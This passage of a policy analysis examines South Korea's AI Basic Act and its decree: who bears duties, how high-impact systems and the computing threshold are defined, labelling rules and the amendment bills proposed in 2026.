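Ryu inherited the policy of minimum regulation. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister under the previous president, announced it on 23 December 2024, three days before the Assembly passed the Act and six months before Ryu took office. He told reporters that the ministry would write the decree on "the principle of minimizing regulations", according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*.

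Ryu's main reason for minimum regulation was the fear of malicious complaints, which was later also the reason for delaying investigations. He also hoped that rules "neither excessive nor insufficient" would make Korea's law a global standard. That aim is hard to reconcile with minimum regulation, because a principle of minimising rules provides no way to tell when they have become insufficient.

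The minister repeated the commitment to minimum regulation on 7 April 2025, days after President Yoon lost office (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea's AI decrees to have minimum regulations, minister reaffirms*, MLex). At the same event, he pressed the parties for money to buy AI chips and warned that Korea could fall further behind.

The new government kept the policy. In September 2025 an official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", Asia Business Daily reported. Two months later the Ministry of Science and ICT explained that it had considered international trends and the growth of the Korean AI industry. Ryu is not on record defending the policy, but the mostly industrial aims he named in August 2025 are compatible with it.

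The ministry usually chose the lighter option where the Act gave it discretion, but it could not drop a duty that the Act imposes.

### Who has to comply

Only AI business operators have duties under the Act. A user is whoever receives the product or service. The Act also recognises "affected persons", whose safety or rights a system significantly affects.

If an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the software firm that sells it is an operator and the applicant is an affected person. The employer seems to be only a user, because it doesn't offer AI to anyone and internal use alone doesn't make it an operator. On that reading, the employer has no duties under the Act even though it decides whom to hire, and the software firm must arrange human supervision even though it has never met the applicant.

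The trade association CCIA (2025) objected that the September 2025 draft applied the term "AI business" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted most duties to fall on deployers, the companies that put a model into a service, because they decide where and how people use it. The proposal would suit the large developers among CCIA's members, but the point is reasonable for general-purpose models, whose developers often cannot know that a customer has started using one to assess loans.

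For high-impact AI, the decree can relieve the deployer instead. If the developer has taken the required measures, both drafts treat the deployer as having taken them too. According to CCIA, the September text applies this only if the deployer doesn't significantly change how the system works. Min argues that the rule frees the vast majority of businesses that use AI from significant responsibility. This overstates the rule's effect, since it covers only the high-impact measures, and an online shop must still tell customers that its chatbot runs on AI. But Min and CCIA, who agree on little else, both think deployers should bear more responsibility.

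According to ZDNet Korea, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, was still complaining in November 2026 that the law was unclear about who had which duties.

### Which systems are high-impact

The ministry could have used the decree to add fields to the Act's list of ten but chose not to, which Min takes as a sign that it did not want wider oversight. To judge a system within a listed field, it relied on the general factors already in the September draft, such as the severity and frequency of the risk.

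Companies have to weigh these factors, but the decree sets no threshold. For example, a company whose system sorts patients' appointment requests by urgency has to consider both that health care is on the list and that a mistake could be serious but rare. The decree doesn't specify how rare mistakes must be for the system to fall below the threshold.

Jeong Won-jun of the Korea Legislation Research Institute wanted the criteria set in legislation because the ministry can rewrite a guideline at any time, and a company that relied on the old one has little protection in court. The argument for guidelines is that hospitals, banks and power stations need different criteria, which change with the technology. Jeong seems to have the better case, at least on the main test. The ministry gave itself only 61 days to revise the decree in 2026, so putting clearer criteria there would not have made them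 unchangeable for years.

The ministry kept the decree short and put the detail in guidelines, which CCIA expected to run to 400 pages. The ministry said the guidelines would clarify companies' duties and prevent the mistaken impression that regulation was expanding. "Minimum regulation" therefore describes the binding text better than the full set of documents a compliance officer has to read.

Lee reports that companies found the definition of high-impact AI unclear, and that Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably lead to gaps and loopholes. This uncertainty may lead a cautious start-up to follow rules that don't apply to it and a less cautious competitor to decide that it is exempt. The business newspaper 이데일리 reported that companies were still raising the criteria as an issue six months after the law took effect.

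If a company disagreed with the ministry's formal decision on its product, the September draft gave it ten days to request a second review, which could take 30 days. CCIA wanted a faster review, perhaps 15 days, for products that were clearly unlikely to be high-impact. It also asked for protection for companies that launched while waiting, if they had reasonably judged that their product was not high-impact. This would be fair to honest companies, but it would also encourage others to launch before a decision and dispute it afterwards. The November draft kept the 30-day period and the possible extension.

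### Paperwork or performance

Operators of high-impact AI must keep their records for five years. CCIA objected most strongly to the decree's requirement that they publish the main points of their plans online. It argued that this went beyond the Act, which requires a risk-management plan but does not require a company to disclose its internal policies or organisation.

If CCIA is right, the ministry broke its own policy of minimum regulation by requiring publication. The Act lets the decree set how companies carry out these measures, so a court might accept the requirement, but it is hard to call it the minimum. The November draft kept the requirement, with an exception for trade secrets. CCIA had also wanted exceptions for personal data, security details and commercially sensitive information. The security exception makes sense, because a detailed account of a system's weak points could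 help an attacker. The exception for commercially sensitive information could have exempted so much that the requirement had little effect.

The think tank ITIF objected to the whole approach. It wanted ministries to set measurable goals for AI in their own sectors, and the national standards institute to design tests of whether systems met them. Lee describes a similar complaint from critics who want stronger protection. They say the rules cover documentation in detail but hardly address whether the system is safe.

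They are right that a company can keep perfect records of a bad system. But someone has to decide what a good result is. For a hiring tool, that means setting limits on the error rate and on the difference between men and women, and companies might find those limits more burdensome than the paperwork. The decree's impact assessment, which companies need only make an effort to carry out, comes closest to this idea. It asks a company to identify the groups and rights affected, the measures it used to evaluate the effects, and its plans for preventing harm and compensating for losses. One of the ministry's examples is sex discrimination against job applicants.

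ITIF also considered the Act's definition of an AI system too broad, because ordinary software, even a statistical model in a spreadsheet, can make predictions and recommendations. It proposed covering only machine-learning systems whose parameters, the numbers that determine their output, are unknown to the provider or user. This would exclude a simple credit-scoring formula whose numbers the bank knows, although a bank using that formula can refuse someone a loan just as unfairly as one using machine learning.

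The ministry could not have adopted that definition anyway. ITIF objected mainly to the Act itself, which a decree could not change. It addressed eight recommendations to the Assembly and five to the ministry, and none of the five concerned labels, the computing threshold or the high-impact duties.

### Labels on AI output

The labelling rules changed little between the September and November drafts. The September draft already included the exemptions and let companies choose between visible and machine-readable labels. The November draft made clear that a company choosing a machine-readable label must also give people guidance they can read. A company offering an image generator could therefore hide a watermark in the file, as long as it told the user in words that AI had made the picture.

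When a company decides how to tell users that realistic content is fake, it must consider their age and physical condition. A small caption might not be enough for elderly users with poor sight.

CCIA wanted one clear label to satisfy both the general labeling duty and the stricter one for realistic fakes. It also asked Korea to accept labels that comply with equivalent foreign rules. This would save global companies money, but the ministry would have to decide which foreign rules were equivalent and reassess them as they changed.

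ITIF would abolish mandatory labels. It argues that watermarks are fragile, differ between countries and give people a false sense of security, because they don't deal with harms such as fraud or stolen work. It prefers voluntary standards for recording where content came from and laws against specific abuses.

Human rights lawyers point to much the same weakness and ask for more protection. As Lee points out, a label on one of the sexually explicit images that Grok produced would not have helped the person in it. Labels protect viewers from being deceived, so the ministry could not have solved this problem with stricter labelling rules. The person depicted needs other laws, and Korea has a separate criminal law on sexual deepfakes.

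### The computing threshold

A common rule of thumb for estimating the training computation, on which the safety duties depend, is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, would take about 9 × 10^25 operations if the model used every parameter for every token. That is just below Korea's threshold of 10^26 but nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The ministry pointed out that California also uses 10^26.

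The threshold stayed the same from September onwards, while the conditions around it became firmer. In 2025, CCIA complained that the three criteria for deciding whether the safety duties applied were only in guidelines, and asked for them to be put in binding rules. The November draft let the ministry add risk factors to the threshold. By September 2026, Financial News was reporting that, under the Act and decree, a system must meet three conditions for the safety duties to apply: it reaches the threshold, uses the most advanced technology and could pose a grave risk to basic rights. The criteria therefore seem to have been moved into binding rules, as CCIA had asked.

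CCIA did not get its main request, which was to drop computation as a measure of risk. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to models Korea would regulate, but that would not be covered because its training took less computation. ITIF agrees that computation predicts risk poorly and wants the AI Safety Research Institute, a body under the ministry, to test systems after release.

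The two extra conditions don't close this gap, because they can exempt a large model from the duties but cannot extend the duties to a smaller one, however dangerous it is. This suits minimum regulation, but it is a poor way to find dangerous models, especially as developers learn to get more capability from less computation.

CCIA also warned that the threshold would affect mostly American companies and might conflict with Korea's trade commitments. But it conceded that the duties were not strict and matched what the industry already did voluntarily. If so, exceeding the threshold places a fairly small burden on a developer, and Min's complaint is stronger, that very few models will ever reach a threshold ten times the European one.

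In September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies were calling for slower development at the frontier, Bae answered that Korea was in no position to slow down, arguing that doing so is a different matter for a country trying to catch up than for a leading one. 안 reports that he also wanted brakes that work properly. The ministry's policy clearly promotes development, but its restraints have had little effect so far because the threshold is so high and enforcement has been postponed.

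### When another law is enough

From the September draft onwards, the ministry accepted companies' compliance with similar rules under other laws as compliance with the corresponding duties for high-impact AI. It gave the Digital Medical Products Act as an example. It consulted the regulators for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data, among others.

A maker of diagnostic software that has already taken equivalent risk-management measures under another law doesn't need to take them again. This is probably the best part of the policy, because it saves work without removing protection, provided the other law requires as much. It helps banks and hospital suppliers more than a start-up in a lightly regulated field, which has no other law to rely on.

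### Changing the Act in 2026

Before the Act took effect, support was growing for an immediate public debate on amending it, according to Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Supporters argued that lawmakers had written the Act before they fully understood how fast AI would develop or how different industries would use it.

The Assembly had already passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, according to Shin & Kim, and the government promulgated them two days before the Act took effect. The revised decree, in force since 21 July 2026, mostly sets out forms of state support, such as investment in AI companies and help for research institutes. Under the amended Act, officials who buy an AI product that turns out badly are not personally liable unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, Asia Business Daily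 reports. This removes an obstacle to public purchasing, but it also gives officials less reason to be careful.

Members of the Assembly then proposed changes to the duties themselves. They filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, and 안 describes the aims of eight:

| Sponsor or subject | Proposed change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Companies set limits on what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | More duties |
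| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | The Act states that developers may use non-personal data for training | Fewer legal doubts for developers |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | No label for simple editing, such as colour correction or generated backgrounds | Fewer duties |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Security checks and access controls when public institutions use AI | More duties for the state |
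| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable labels, service companies add visible ones | Duties divided by role |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety | More state control |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | AI that assigns or manages work counts as high-impact | More systems covered |
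| Children and teenagers | The state counts them among the groups vulnerable to AI | More protection |

The division doesn't follow party lines. The ruling Democratic Party has bills that add duties and one that removes some, and the conservative People Power Party has a bill for more state control.

Kim Woo-young's bill addresses the start-ups' complaint about partly edited work and would probably do little harm, though a generated background can mislead as much as a generated face. Ahn's bill would settle part of the argument over developers and deployers. Jeon's bill would close a strange gap in the Act, which covers AI used to decide whether to hire someone but does not list AI used to manage that person afterwards. The government could add that field by decree without waiting for the Assembly.

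The ministry has been preparing its own amendments. In late March it set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. A smaller working group began drafting clauses from the discussions in September, 이 reports, and the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter. The working group is also considering the bills in the Assembly and newer subjects such as AI agents. Where opinions are sharply divided, it may write two or more versions of a clause, leaving the choice between them for later.

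Civil society so has a formal role in revising the Act. The critics Lee describes want more effective thresholds, clearer accountability and real consequences for companies. These demands go beyond clarification, and a principle the government adopted in November makes them harder to achieve.

On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones. Under this policy, the government will focus on clarifying existing standards for companies rather than adding duties, 김 reports. It will legislate quickly if the misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's full-time vice chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to Electronic Times.

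The volume of bills was a practical reason for some order, as lawmakers had filed 477 mentioning AI in about 29 months, more than four times the monthly rate in the previous Assembly. But the exception for real dangers means that new protection will tend to come after the harm, which is a major drawback if the harm is serious.

An early test may be a law that the media regulator, the Korea Media Communications Commission, proposed in September. Electronic Times reports that it would regulate AI services offered over communications networks and give people the right to refuse AI and to demand an explanation. The regulator wants a separate law because it sees threats to users, such as the distortion of public opinion. Under the November principle, it would first have to show why amending the AI Basic Act would not be enough.
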